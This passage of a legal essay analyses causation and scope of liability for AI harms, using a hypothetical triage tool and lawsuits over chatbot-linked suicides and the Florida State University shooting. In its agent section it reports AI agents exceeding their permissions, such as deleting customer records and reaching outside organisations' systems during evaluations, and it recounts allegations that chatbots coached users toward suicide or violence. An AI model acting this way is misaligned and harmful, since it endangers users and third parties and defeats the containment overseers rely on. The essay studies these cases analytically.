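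In *March v Stramare* (1991), a drunk and speeding driver hit a lorry parked at night along the centre line of a road with its hazard lights on. The High Court of Australia held that both the driving and the parking had caused the crash. Most of the judges said that the but-for test was useful but not exclusive, and that common sense and value judgments also mattered. Justice Deane warned that, under the test, an accident with two independent causes could turn out to have no cause at all. Justice McHugh wanted to keep the test and treat everything else openly as policy. His position makes clear what the judge is doing, but it does not explain why both fires in *Anderson* seem to be causes even before we consider policy. New South Wales has since written a requirement of necessity into its Civil Liability Act 2002, with a separate provision for exceptional cases.

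The strongest recent support in England for treating redundant contributions as causes is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), an insurance dispute over business losses in the Covid-19 lockdowns. Some of the policies covered losses from a disease occurring within a set distance of the premises. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the local cases. The court rejected this argument and treated each case of illness as an equally effective cause of the national measures. It used an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff when about thirteen would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, but it would be strange to say that none of them caused the bus to fall.

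Insurance Times reports that policyholders with this type of cover had to show only one case of Covid-19 within the relevant radius. The triage patient's lawyers would no doubt cite the decision. But the judges were interpreting contracts, and an insurer may have agreed to cover more than a careless stranger must pay for.

Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, says that courts increasingly accept the NESS test once they learn of it. He is the test's main advocate, so his claim should be treated with some caution. Still, the reasoning about both the car on the mountain road and the bus on the cliff uses the NESS test without naming it.

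### Objections to the test

The most searching criticism of the NESS test comes from Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, who admire the test but doubt that anyone has properly defined "sufficient". If a set is sufficient whenever the laws of nature mean the result must follow, which is the natural reading, the test could wrongly count a falling barometer as a cause of the coming storm, when a change in air pressure causes both. Porter and colleagues, who adopt the NESS test for AI accidents, accept that cases like this probably need a more sophisticated framework.

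Fumerton and Kress find the same problem in pre-emption. A ship heading upriver cannot reach its port because a collapsed bridge blocks the river. Another bridge has collapsed further up. Wright says that the upper bridge did not delay the ship, because the ship never reached it. Fumerton and Kress reply that a blocked channel and a ship below the blockage guarantee that the ship will not arrive. On the natural reading, then, the upper bridge passes the test.

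Wright responds by requiring *causal* sufficiency, which means that every step in the causal process must have actually happened. The upper bridge could delay the ship only if the ship reached it, and the poison in the axe case could kill only if it finished acting on the body. Fumerton and Kress accept that this requirement may give the right results, but say it makes the definition circular, "nearly tantamount to defining causation as causation". Wright and Puppe rely on Mill's account, in which a causal law must hold without exception, come from observation, and belong to the simplest set of laws that explains events.

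Philosophers still disagree about whether that avoids the circularity, but the question matters less in court, because a judge does not have to define causation without using the idea of a cause. Experts can explain the facts the judge needs, such as how fires spread or how a tool turns a score into an alert. For the two AI agents, a log showing that the database was already gone at 2:05 would settle the matter.

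Chance creates a separate difficulty. Fumerton and Kress imagine a house destroyed by a bomb whose trigger is a radioactive element with a half-life of a thousand years. The bomb happens to go off after five minutes. Nothing guaranteed the explosion, so planting the bomb was not part of any sufficient set, although it was obviously a cause. The but-for test correctly identifies it as a cause, but that test fails too if somebody else's ordinary bomb would have destroyed the house ten minutes later. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random raises a similar worry. The problem is often smaller in software, because the random choices usually come from a number generator. If the developer has kept the generator's starting value, that value can be included in the sufficient set.

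The NESS test counts a very large number of omissions as causes. Fumerton and Kress point out that when a railway worker fails to pull a switch and two trains collide, Bill Gates's failure to supervise the switch also passes the test, because the collision required that nobody else was watching the worker. Neither they nor Wright consider this a serious defect. The law considers only wrongful conduct, and Gates had no duty to watch the switch. It then limits liability further through proximate cause.

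Cases with two wrongful omissions are harder. Suppose a mechanic fails to repair a car's brakes, and the driver then fails to press them. By the reasoning that Wright applied to the upper bridge, the bad brakes were not a cause, because the driver never used them. Or suppose a hospital's AI tool fails to send an alert on a night when the pager network that would have carried it is down. By the same reasoning, the tool's failure was a cause and the network's was not, because the network had no alert to carry. But one could also say that the broken network had already made it impossible for any doctor to receive an alert. I find no neutral way to choose between these descriptions from the facts alone. The choice depends on which sequence of steps the court treats as the real one.

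Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, exposes another weakness in the NESS test by turning it into precise rules for a computer model. If the sales firm had configured its agent properly, only the billing agent would have deleted the database. Yet the test, followed link by link, would absurdly count the sales firm as a cause of the loss. The sales agent left the database in place, which allowed the billing agent to delete it, and the deletion caused the loss. Beckers's own example is two assassins, one of whom does not shoot.

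His remedy, first set out in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), adds the condition that conduct counts as a cause only if some alternative conduct would not have led to the harm by the same route or part of it. If the sales agent had deleted the database, that would also have caused the loss, by a shorter part of the same route, so the agent's restraint does not count as a cause.

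The results of this version can depend heavily on the causal model it is applied to, as the triage example shows. If the model runs directly from the faults to the alert, all four parties are causes, as before. But an engineer might reasonably include the score as a separate step. The hospital's choice to raise the threshold to 60 then no longer counts as a cause, because the actual score of 46 would have produced no alert at a threshold of 50 either. The technical faults no longer count as causes either. Had one of them been corrected, the score would have been 58, which is still below 60 and would have blocked the alert by the same route. Only the clinician remains a cause, which is the same result as under the but-for test.

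A defender of Wright's test could still count the hospital as a cause by listing the condition as "a score below 60", which was true, instead of "a score of 46". This description seems better because it does not let one party's fault hide another's, but the formal rules don't require it. Enno Fischer (2024) argues more generally in *Broken brakes and dreaming drivers* that formal definitions of causation can help lawyers only if someone can supply a suitable model of the case.

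### One labeller among thousands

The mislabelled data in the triage example probably came from many people. Suppose 1,200 labellers each made a few careless errors, and each person's errors took 0.01 points off the score, 12 points in all. Correcting one labeller's work would have raised the score only from 46 to 46.01, so no single labeller is a but-for cause.

Under the NESS test, each of the 1,200 labellers is a cause. One set of conditions contains the raised threshold and the errors of 1,001 labellers, but not the untested update. With this set, the score is 59.99, just below the threshold of 60, so no alert comes. If any one of those labellers had made no errors, the score would be exactly 60, which triggers the alert. Every labeller belongs to some set of this kind. Real training is rarely this tidy. One person's errors may not change a model's output for a given patient at all, and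 a labeller whose errors had no effect would not be a cause.

It makes more sense to treat a labeller with a 0.01-point effect as a cause of a $1,000,000 injury, and deal with the smallness of the contribution elsewhere, than to treat the labeller as no cause at all. Many people will find this excessive. But if each labeller's errors are too small to count, then 1,200 labellers can together take off 12 points without any of them being a cause. The mill owners in *Warren* could likewise have said that each one's effect on the creek was too small to count.

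Under section 36 of the third Restatement, harm falls outside the scope of a person's liability if their negligence made only a trivial contribution to a set of causes under section 27. The labeller remains a factual cause but does not have to pay. English law excludes such contributions at the causation stage instead, because under *Wardlaw* a negligible contribution is not material. The result for a single labeller would probably be the same.

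The American exclusion applies only to overdetermined harm. If every other fault had left the score at exactly 60 and one labeller's errors had pushed it down to 59.99, those errors would be a but-for cause, and section 36 would not protect the labeller. Two people could therefore make identical mistakes and be treated differently because of what others did.

Section 36 also sets no percentage, and a court would have to decide what to compare the contribution with. If all the contributions are equally tiny, as in *Warren*, excusing each of them would leave the injured person with nobody to sue. The exclusion works best when there are a few large contributors and many small ones. The dataset builder could not rely on it by arguing that each labeller's mistakes were small, because the data it supplied used up 12 points of a 20-point margin.

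## How far along the chain liability reaches

Under the NESS test, all four parties in the triage example caused the injury, and so did many of the 1,200 people who labelled the data. The test has no natural stopping point, so the clinician's medical school and whoever installed the hospital's servers are causes too. Proximate cause is the rule that limits which of these causes can lead to liability. Its name is misleading, because by this stage nobody disputes causation, and the American Law Institute now prefers the term "scope of liability".

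The rule matters for AI because dataset builders and developers rarely hurt anyone directly. Someone else nearly always acts between their mistake and the injury, for example by changing a setting, trusting an answer or committing a crime. The earlier party will argue that this later act should end its liability.

### Foreseeability and the risk that made the conduct careless

Most courts ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen the harm. The leading English authority is *The Wagon Mound* (1961), an appeal from Australia to the Privy Council. A ship leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, sparks from welding set it alight, and the fire damaged a wharf. The defendants were not liable for the fire because, on the evidence, they could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The decision replaced a rule that made defendants liable for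 any damage that followed directly from their carelessness.

Only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the way it comes about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. The explosion was unforeseeable, but burns were an obvious danger of leaving lamps where children play, so the House of Lords allowed his claim. In the same way, it is enough for the developer of a diagnostic tool to foresee that an ill patient might go untreated, without foreseeing which patient the tool will fail or why.

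The result of the foreseeability test depends on how one describes the harm. "A chatbot may distress a vulnerable user" sounds foreseeable, but a message-by-message account of one user's last three months does not. No rule sets the right level of detail, so results are hard to predict.

Section 29 of the third Restatement therefore uses a narrower test, which limits liability for careless conduct to harm that results from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. In the textbook example, a father hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on somebody's foot and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might fire it. The broken toe did not result from that risk, so the father's carelessness does not make him liable for it.

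Suppose a dataset builder carelessly leaves patients' names in a set of scans, all of which come from one old machine. A model trained on the scans misses a tumour in a scan from a newer machine. Supplying the scans is a cause of the missed tumour, but leaving the names in is careless only because it endangers privacy. To hold the builder liable for the missed tumour, the patient would need to show a different fault, such as failing to tell the developer where the scans came from.

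The two tests usually agree, since a careful person guards against the risks that a careful person can foresee. Florida, where two of the most closely watched chatbot disputes arose, uses foreseeability to decide both duty and proximate cause. In *McCain v Florida Power Corporation* (1992), its supreme court said that a duty of care arises when conduct foreseeably creates a general zone of risk. Proximate cause depends on whether the specific injury was foreseeable, which excludes freakish and improbable injuries. A developer can therefore owe a duty to the public and still not be liable for a particular accident.

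### Later acts that end liability and later acts that don't

A later act or event that contributes to the harm is an intervening act, and it is superseding if it ends the earlier party's liability. Hart and Honoré, who originated the idea behind the NESS test, thought that a free, deliberate and informed act by another adult normally does so. This view has some merit, because the harm seems to belong to the person who chose to do it.

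But the principle has a large exception. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left two horses unattended in a London street, and they bolted when a boy threw a stone at them. A policeman was injured stopping them and recovered damages from the driver's employer. The boy's mischief was no excuse, because such mischief is one reason not to leave horses alone in a busy street. Under the general rule in section 449 of the second American Restatement, an act does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is what makes the defendant careless, even if the act is a crime.

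In an AI case, it is useful to ask whether the earlier party should have taken precautions against each later act. The answer depends on the product and on what that party knew.

### Careless reliance by a user

People trust software more than they should, and developers know it. A user's failure to check an answer is therefore a weak reason to end the developer's liability, particularly if the developer advertises the product as a way to save the time that checking takes.

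The English medical case *Wright v Cambridge Medical Group* (2011) comes close to the usual AI dispute. A family doctor negligently delayed sending a baby to hospital, and the hospital then treated her negligently too, leaving her with a permanently damaged hip. The doctor argued that the hospital's failings had ended the practice's liability, but a majority of the Court of Appeal disagreed. If an AI tool caused the delay instead of the doctor, a later mistake by hospital staff should not ordinarily excuse the tool's developer either.

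Two recent suits concern users who relied on a chatbot for their own care. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor's allegation that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. OpenAI could argue in both cases that a sensible person would have asked a doctor. That argument better supports reducing the damages than rejecting the claim, since the danger of bad medical advice is that people will follow it.

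Reliance can still end liability when it is unreasonable enough. In the Scottish case *McKew v Holland & Hannen & Cubitts* (1969), a man's leg tended to give way because of an injury that was his employer's fault. He started down a steep staircase with no handrail and without help, fell, and broke his ankle. The House of Lords held that his own unreasonable conduct had caused the second injury. A clinician who follows a tool despite knowing that an update has made it unreliable is in a similar position. The same may be true of someone who uses a tool for a purpose unrelated to what its maker offered, such as asking a translation app for a drug dose.

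A warning doesn't by itself determine whether a developer is liable. If the developer knows that users ignore a notice telling them to verify every answer, unverified use is still foreseeable. A warning helps the developer more when it identifies a specific weakness and reaches someone who can act on it.

### A deployer that changes the product or its purpose

Deployers adjust thresholds, add instructions, connect new data and sometimes retrain the model. Two New York decisions about modified machinery illustrate how such changes could affect the developer's liability. In *Robinson v Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. The manufacturer had known about the hole but was not liable for a design defect. In *Liriano v Hobart* (1998), a shop removed the guard from a meat grinder and a teenage employee lost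 his hand. The same court held that the manufacturer might still be liable for failing to warn of the danger of using the grinder without its guard.

Together, the decisions give a developer some protection when a customer disables a safeguard, but not if the developer kept quiet about a danger it knew customers were creating. The comparison with software is imperfect, because a customer who moves a slider in a settings menu is using the design as the developer built it, unlike one who cuts through a steel gate. A developer that supplies an adjustable threshold has invited customers to adjust it, and should expect some of them to set it badly. The developer also often stays connected to the product and can see from usage records what its customers have done, which a manufacturer of meat grinders could not.

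California's standard jury instruction on misuse and modification requires the defendant to prove that the misuse or modification was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions limits liability according to a system's intended use.

Off-label use, meaning use for a purpose the developer did not intend, follows the same logic. A hospital that runs an adult triage tool on newborns has probably taken on the risk itself if the developer clearly restricted the tool to adults. If the developer's sales staff knew about this use and renewed the contract anyway, the restriction would look like a formality.

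Sometimes the developer itself promoted the deployment that went wrong. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* summarises a North Carolina couple's allegations that Google negligently put a dangerous version of its Gemini model on school-issued laptops and that the model coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning suicide. The school is a deployer in this chain, but if Google supplied Gemini for pupils' laptops, it could hardly claim that a pupil's use of the model was outside its intended use.

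### A user's crime and the Florida State University shooting

Of all later acts, a deliberate crime is the most likely to end an earlier party's liability. A shop that sells a kitchen knife, for example, is not liable when the buyer stabs someone with it. The usual exceptions are cases where the defendant had a specific reason to expect the crime. In *Kitchen v K-Mart* (1997), a shop sold a rifle to a visibly drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. The Florida Supreme Court held that she could recover damages from the shop. The man's crime did not end the shop's liability, because the risk that a drunk buyer will misuse a gun is the reason not to sell him one.

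Several suits over a shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 depend on this distinction. The fullest account of the claimants' case is in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), which the widow of Tiru Chabba, one of two people killed, filed in federal court in May. She is also suing Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the attack. PBS reports that he has pleaded not guilty to murder.

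Joshi alleges the following chain. OpenAI released a product it had reason to know was dangerous. Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months, and any thinking person would have concluded from the conversations that he was planning to hurt people. He took guns from his stepmother and uploaded photographs of them to ChatGPT, which explained how they worked. According to PBS, he also asked when the student union was busiest. He arrived on campus at about 11:00, used ChatGPT again while he waited, and began shooting at about 11:57. ChatGPT never ended the conversations or alerted a human.

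OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave factual answers widely available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal (Fortune, 2026). According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI adds in its motion to dismiss that it had no means of knowing about the plan and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack. There are other suits, including one by a survivor (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). By late October OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss three of them, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Joshi has also had to answer a free-speech defence, which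 would apply whatever the court thought about causation (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

These arguments are about what a court should do with allegations that nobody has yet proved, but we can still see where each side is strong.

The point about public information is a but-for argument. If Ikner could have found the same facts with a search engine, he might have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT explained how to use a shotgun, but also that the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner then used a handgun. The shotgun advice therefore did little to cause the deaths, and her case depends more on what ChatGPT told him about the handgun, the place and the time.

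The public availability of the information does not answer her other complaint, that the system should have alerted someone. Unlike a library book on firearms, the system can detect that a user has spent months describing a grievance. But she would have difficulty showing that an alert would have prevented the harm. If the user sent the revealing messages only from the car park, reviewers and police had less than an hour to act. If the user sent them earlier, there was more time, but the messages were probably easier to mistake for curiosity.

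OpenAI's claim that it could not have known the plan is also a better answer to the complaint about failing to warn the police than to the one about ChatGPT's design. A duty to warn the police about a particular man depends on knowing something about him. A developer can have a duty to design a chatbot that stops helping when a conversation turns towards violence without knowing who will be violent, just as a carmaker must design for crashes without knowing which driver will crash. KEYT quotes the broader version of the design claim, that ChatGPT's design created "an obvious and foreseeable risk of harm to the public". Under section 449, if a court accepts that a careful developer would have designed the chatbot to guard against users planning violence, it cannot treat such violence as a superseding act.

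Joshi may find it harder to persuade the court that such a duty exists. Florida courts have been cautious about imposing one. In *Boynton v Burglass* (1991), an appeal court there refused to hold a psychiatrist liable for failing to warn the victim of a patient's violence, partly because violence is so hard to predict. It would be odd to expect more of a software company than of a psychiatrist. But the psychiatrist had not helped the patient commit violence, whereas Joshi alleges that ChatGPT helped Ikner. The closest comparison is probably *Kitchen*, and the question would then be whether Ikner's messages were as clear a warning as a buyer's visible drunkenness.

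### A user's self-harm

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own free choice, which ended everybody else's liability, but they have made exceptions where the defendant had a duty to prevent it. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), police left a prisoner they knew was a suicide risk in a cell where he was able to kill himself. The House of Lords held them liable but halved the damages. It makes no sense to say that an act breaks the chain of causation if the defendant's duty was to prevent that act. A defendant may also be liable for causing the state of mind that led to the suicide. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a worker became severely depressed after a factory accident and killed himself nearly six years later, and his employer had to compensate his widow.

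California recognises similar exceptions. *Tate v Canonica* (1960) makes a negligent defendant liable for a suicide if the negligence caused an impulse the person could not control, but not if the person understood what they were doing and could have stopped. In *Nally v Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. The state's supreme court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no general duty to prevent suicide. Lawyers for a chatbot company could make good use of *Nally*, but the pastors had at most failed to help, whereas the families suing AI companies say the product made things worse.

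#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first of these suits to produce a substantial ruling concerned Sewell Setzer, who died in February 2024 at age 14. He had spent ten months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app for conversing with fictional personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The account that follows comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage a judge must assume the claimant's allegations are true, so none of the account is a finding of fact.

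The alleged chain starts at Google. The founders worked there on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google declined to release, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 and launched their own app, which Google supplied with specialised computing. The app's characters imitated human habits such as typing and hesitating, and many claimed to be real people. Sewell became dependent on the app within a couple of months. His schoolwork suffered, and a therapist who did not know about the app thought social media was responsible. His parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few affectionate messages with his favourite character, and killed himself moments later.

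Several people besides the defendants were involved, but none looks like a superseding cause. The therapist's mistake, for example, was understandable because the child had hidden his use of an app. Whether Sewell's own later act was a superseding cause is a harder question.

The defendants' motions hardly addressed it. They argued mainly that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output and that the app is not a product. The judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output is speech, and she allowed most claims to continue. Winston & Strawn (2025), a law firm, quotes her view that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app. That view ties the death to how the company built the app, not only to what a character said on one evening. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the judge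 dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

*Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle this suit and several brought by other families. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Unless the settlement has failed, no jury will decide whether the app caused Sewell's death. A settlement is not an admission of liability, and other courts can still consult the ruling on what Garcia was entitled to try to prove.

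#### Raine v. OpenAI and the later suits

The parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a note. They also say that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and nobody intervened. In its formal answer, OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed his misuse of the product. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that he had thought about suicide long before he began using it.

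The misuse argument seems the weakest of these. A distressed teenager breaking the terms of use is not extraordinary, and safeguards exist to deal with such behaviour. The argument that he might have died anyway, given his earlier suicidal thoughts, is stronger, but it concerns factual causation. It also counts against OpenAI, since the more plainly he was at risk, the easier his death was to foresee.

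In one of the newer cases, by contrast, the claimants' lawyers describe Mathias Habib as a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental illness (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The suit alleges that ChatGPT, without prompting, led him into conversations that persuaded him that life was suffering and death was freedom. According to the lawyers' press release, police found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, there is no obvious competing explanation for his death. But OpenAI can argue that nothing about him would have alerted it, and his family will need to show that the design was dangerous for children in general. Two other claimants, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived what their lawyers call AI-induced psychosis, so their suits do not raise the question of whether suicide was a superseding act.

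Many more cases are pending. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports another mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints against the company in two days of October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. California has grouped many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding, so its courts could settle the rules on suicide and chatbots for many families at once.

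### Suppliers of components, raw materials and data

The claims against Google in *Garcia* matter to every upstream supplier because Google did not run the app. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied section 5 of the Restatement on products liability, which makes a component supplier liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

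The judge reasoned that if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, then Google had supplied nothing. But Garcia also alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services. The judge found those allegations sufficient for the claim to continue. She contrasted them with a case in which a firm had designed car seats together with the carmaker, which was not substantial participation. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing to continue. Google's spokesperson told Law360 that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

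No such authority exists for dataset builders, but the same rule's official comments on raw materials give a workable guide. Under those comments, sand or gravel cannot have a defective design, though a contaminated batch is defective, and whoever decides to use a sound material for an unsuitable job is responsible for that decision. A federal appeals court relied on similar reasoning in the *TMJ Implants* litigation (1996). DuPont had sold Teflon to a company that used it in jaw implants, which broke down in patients' bodies. The court held that DuPont was not liable because Teflon is a safe material with many uses and the other company designed the implant.

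A large collection of ordinary web text resembles the gravel. It has too many uses for its supplier to follow them all, and training a medical tool on it is the developer's own choice. Labels made to order for one hospital tool resemble a component. The dataset builder knows what the buyer will do with them, and mislabelling them is like contamination. If the builder also helps to decide which categories the model should predict, or advises on how to correct the model's errors, it begins to participate in integrating the labels into the tool.

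Just as a buyer can usually test gravel for contamination, a developer should check a sample of any labels it buys. Not checking is careless, but careless buyers are common enough that this should not normally end the dataset builder's liability. The answer would be different if the developer found the errors and trained on the data anyway.

It is also unclear whether data counts as a product. American courts have long been reluctant to apply product liability to information, so an injured person may have to prove negligence instead. The EU's new Product Liability Directive includes intangible items in its definition of a component, and it covers digital services such as the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. But under the directive, information is not a product. A faulty training set could be classed as either a component or information, and the question will remain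 open until a court decides it.

### An AI agent's own choice

An AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as producing text, can do things nobody told it to do. A company whose agent has caused damage may try to argue that the agent's own decision was the intervening act.

On Hart and Honoré's view, the argument fails because the principle concerns free and informed acts by people. Accepting the argument could also leave the injured person without a defendant, since nobody can sue an AI agent. The horses in *Haynes*, which also made a choice of a kind, are a better comparison. The court asked only whether leaving them unattended had created the danger. For an AI agent, the question is similarly whether a careful developer or deployer would have guarded against this kind of behaviour.

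California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The statute covers every stage of the chain after dataset building, so neither a hospital that uses an AI tool nor the tool's developer can raise this defence.

A rule that bars a developer from arguing "the agent did it by itself" changes less than its opponents might fear, because a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. For example, a developer can still argue that no careful developer could have anticipated that an agent would do this. A skilled lawyer will try to present the barred argument as the permitted one. A court can tell the two apart by asking what evidence supports the claim. Test results, earlier incidents and the permissions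 that the agent held all bear on foreseeability, but the mere fact that no human chose the particular action does not.

As with the manhole in *Hughes*, liability depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. Suppose a firm gives an agent permission to delete files and tells it to reduce storage costs, and the agent deletes a customer's records. The firm may never have imagined the agent's reasoning, but losing data is an obvious danger of giving software the power to delete it. If an agent with permission only to book flights instead broke into a hotel's computer system, a few years ago the firm could reasonably have argued that nobody could have foreseen it.

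In July 2026 Anthropic reported that agents had reached outside organisations' systems during evaluations. In such a case, the developer is responsible for the model and for what it knew about the model's tendencies. Whoever runs the evaluation, whether the developer or a contractor, is responsible for the task, the agent's permissions and the barriers between the test and the internet. The outside organisation is responsible for securing its own systems, but weak security would at most reduce the damages it could recover, because keeping an agent inside a test is meant to protect organisations that know nothing about the test. The agent is a cause of the harm but bears no responsibility for it. Once such a report is public, other developers will also find it harder to say that they could not have expected the same thing.

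The state attorneys general are already using incidents this way. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states' complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Iowa's includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

### Proximate cause in the triage example

For each party in the triage example, the table lists the risk that made the party's conduct careless and the later acts it could try to blame.

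| Party | Risk that made its conduct careless | Later acts it could blame | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset builder | Low scores for patients who are seriously ill | Untested update, raised threshold, unread chart | Within scope if it knew the data was for triage |
| Developer | Low scores after a faulty update | Raised threshold, unread chart | Within scope |
| Hospital | Missed alerts for borderline scores | Unread chart | Within scope |
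| Clinician | Sending home a patient whose chart showed danger | None | Within scope |

The other three parties would all rely on the clinician's later omission, but it should not help them much. A hospital buys an alert system because busy clinicians overlook things, and an overlooked chart is one of the lapses the alerts are meant to guard against. *Wright v Cambridge Medical Group* supports the same conclusion in England. The position would change if the clinician had read the chart, understood the danger and discharged the patient anyway. The clinician would then have learned nothing new from an alert, so the faults in the tool would have made no difference.

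The developer has a better argument about the threshold, but not a winning one. It recommended 50 and the hospital chose 60, but the developer supplied the setting, and hospitals make 10-point increases like this when staff complain about too many alerts. Without the two technical faults, the tool would have given this patient a score of 70 and triggered the alert at either threshold. Had the hospital chosen 75, a correct score of 70 would not have triggered an alert. The developer could then argue much more persuasively that the hospital had switched off the protection for patients like this one, especially if the developer's manual warned against going above 60.

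A dataset builder's liability depends almost entirely on what it knew about how its data would be used. If it labelled emergency patients' records for a triage tool, a patient going untreated is the harm that accurate labels were meant to prevent. If it sold the same records for research into hospital billing, and the developer used them for something else, its position is close to DuPont's.

Liability also depends on the kind of injury. Suppose the patient's illness had done no damage, but a bus had hit the patient on the way home. All four faults would have helped put the patient on that road at that moment, but none of the four parties would be liable, because the danger of traffic is not what makes it careless to mislabel data, skip a test, raise a threshold or leave a chart unread.

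## Causation and shared guilt in criminal law

All four parties in the triage example may owe the patient damages, but convicting any of them of a crime would be much harder. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, including causation if the crime requires a result such as death. It must usually also prove a guilty state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Where negligence is enough for a serious offence, it normally has to be far worse than the carelessness that supports a civil claim.

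The English case *R v Broughton* (2020) shows how much the standard of proof matters. A man at a music festival gave his girlfriend a drug and failed to get her medical help as she became dangerously ill. An expert put her chance of survival with prompt treatment at 90 percent, more than enough to prove causation in a civil claim. The Court of Appeal quashed his manslaughter conviction because the remaining 10 percent left a reasonable doubt. If there is a 75 percent chance that a fault in an AI system caused a death, the family can win damages, but that figure alone could not support a conviction for causing the death.

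Criminal courts do not divide guilt into percentages. If two people cause the same death with the required state of mind, each is guilty of the whole offence, although the judge may give the less culpable one a lighter sentence. The victim's carelessness may reduce civil damages, but it does not make a defendant only partly guilty.

### But-for causation and remote results

The leading U.S. case on factual causation in criminal law is the Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka died after a drug binge that included heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law requires at least 20 years in prison if a death "results from" the use of a drug the defendant supplied. Two experts testified that the heroin, together with other drugs, had contributed to Banka's death, but neither could say that he would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jurors that a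 contributing cause was enough, and they convicted Burrage.

All nine justices agreed that the 20-year penalty could not stand. Justice Scalia's opinion reads "results from" as requiring but-for causation. If a baseball team wins 1–0, the victory results from its one home run, but nobody would say the same of an early home run in a 5–2 win. The government had argued that each drug should count if it contributed to a combined effect that killed the user, but the Court disagreed, partly because the government could not specify how large a contribution had to be. The Court left open what happens when a drug would have been enough on its own to kill the user.

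*Burrage* interprets one federal statute, and courts in several states accept a "substantial" or "contributing" factor instead. Its reasoning would still make many AI harms seriously difficult to prosecute, because an accident may result from several modest faults, none of them necessary or sufficient alone. Each of those faults can count as a cause under the NESS test, but not in a criminal court that follows *Burrage*.

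Burrage remained guilty of selling heroin, which carries a substantial sentence whether or not anybody dies. Legislatures can similarly make it a crime to release certain AI systems without testing them. Prosecutors would then not have to prove that a test would have saved anyone.

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, adds a limit similar to proximate cause. For crimes of intention or knowledge, it compares the actual result with what the defendant intended or expected. For recklessness or negligence, it compares the result with the risk the defendant knew about or should have known about. A harm of the same kind that happens in a different way still counts, unless it is "too remote or accidental" to have a just bearing on guilt. Suppose a developer knowingly sells a tool that misses heart attacks. If a patient whom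 the tool sends home dies of a heart attack, the death is within the risk the developer knew about. If the patient instead calls an ambulance the next day and dies when it crashes, a jury could find the death too accidental. The rule explicitly requires a moral judgment, so its results are hard to predict.

### A later person's free choice

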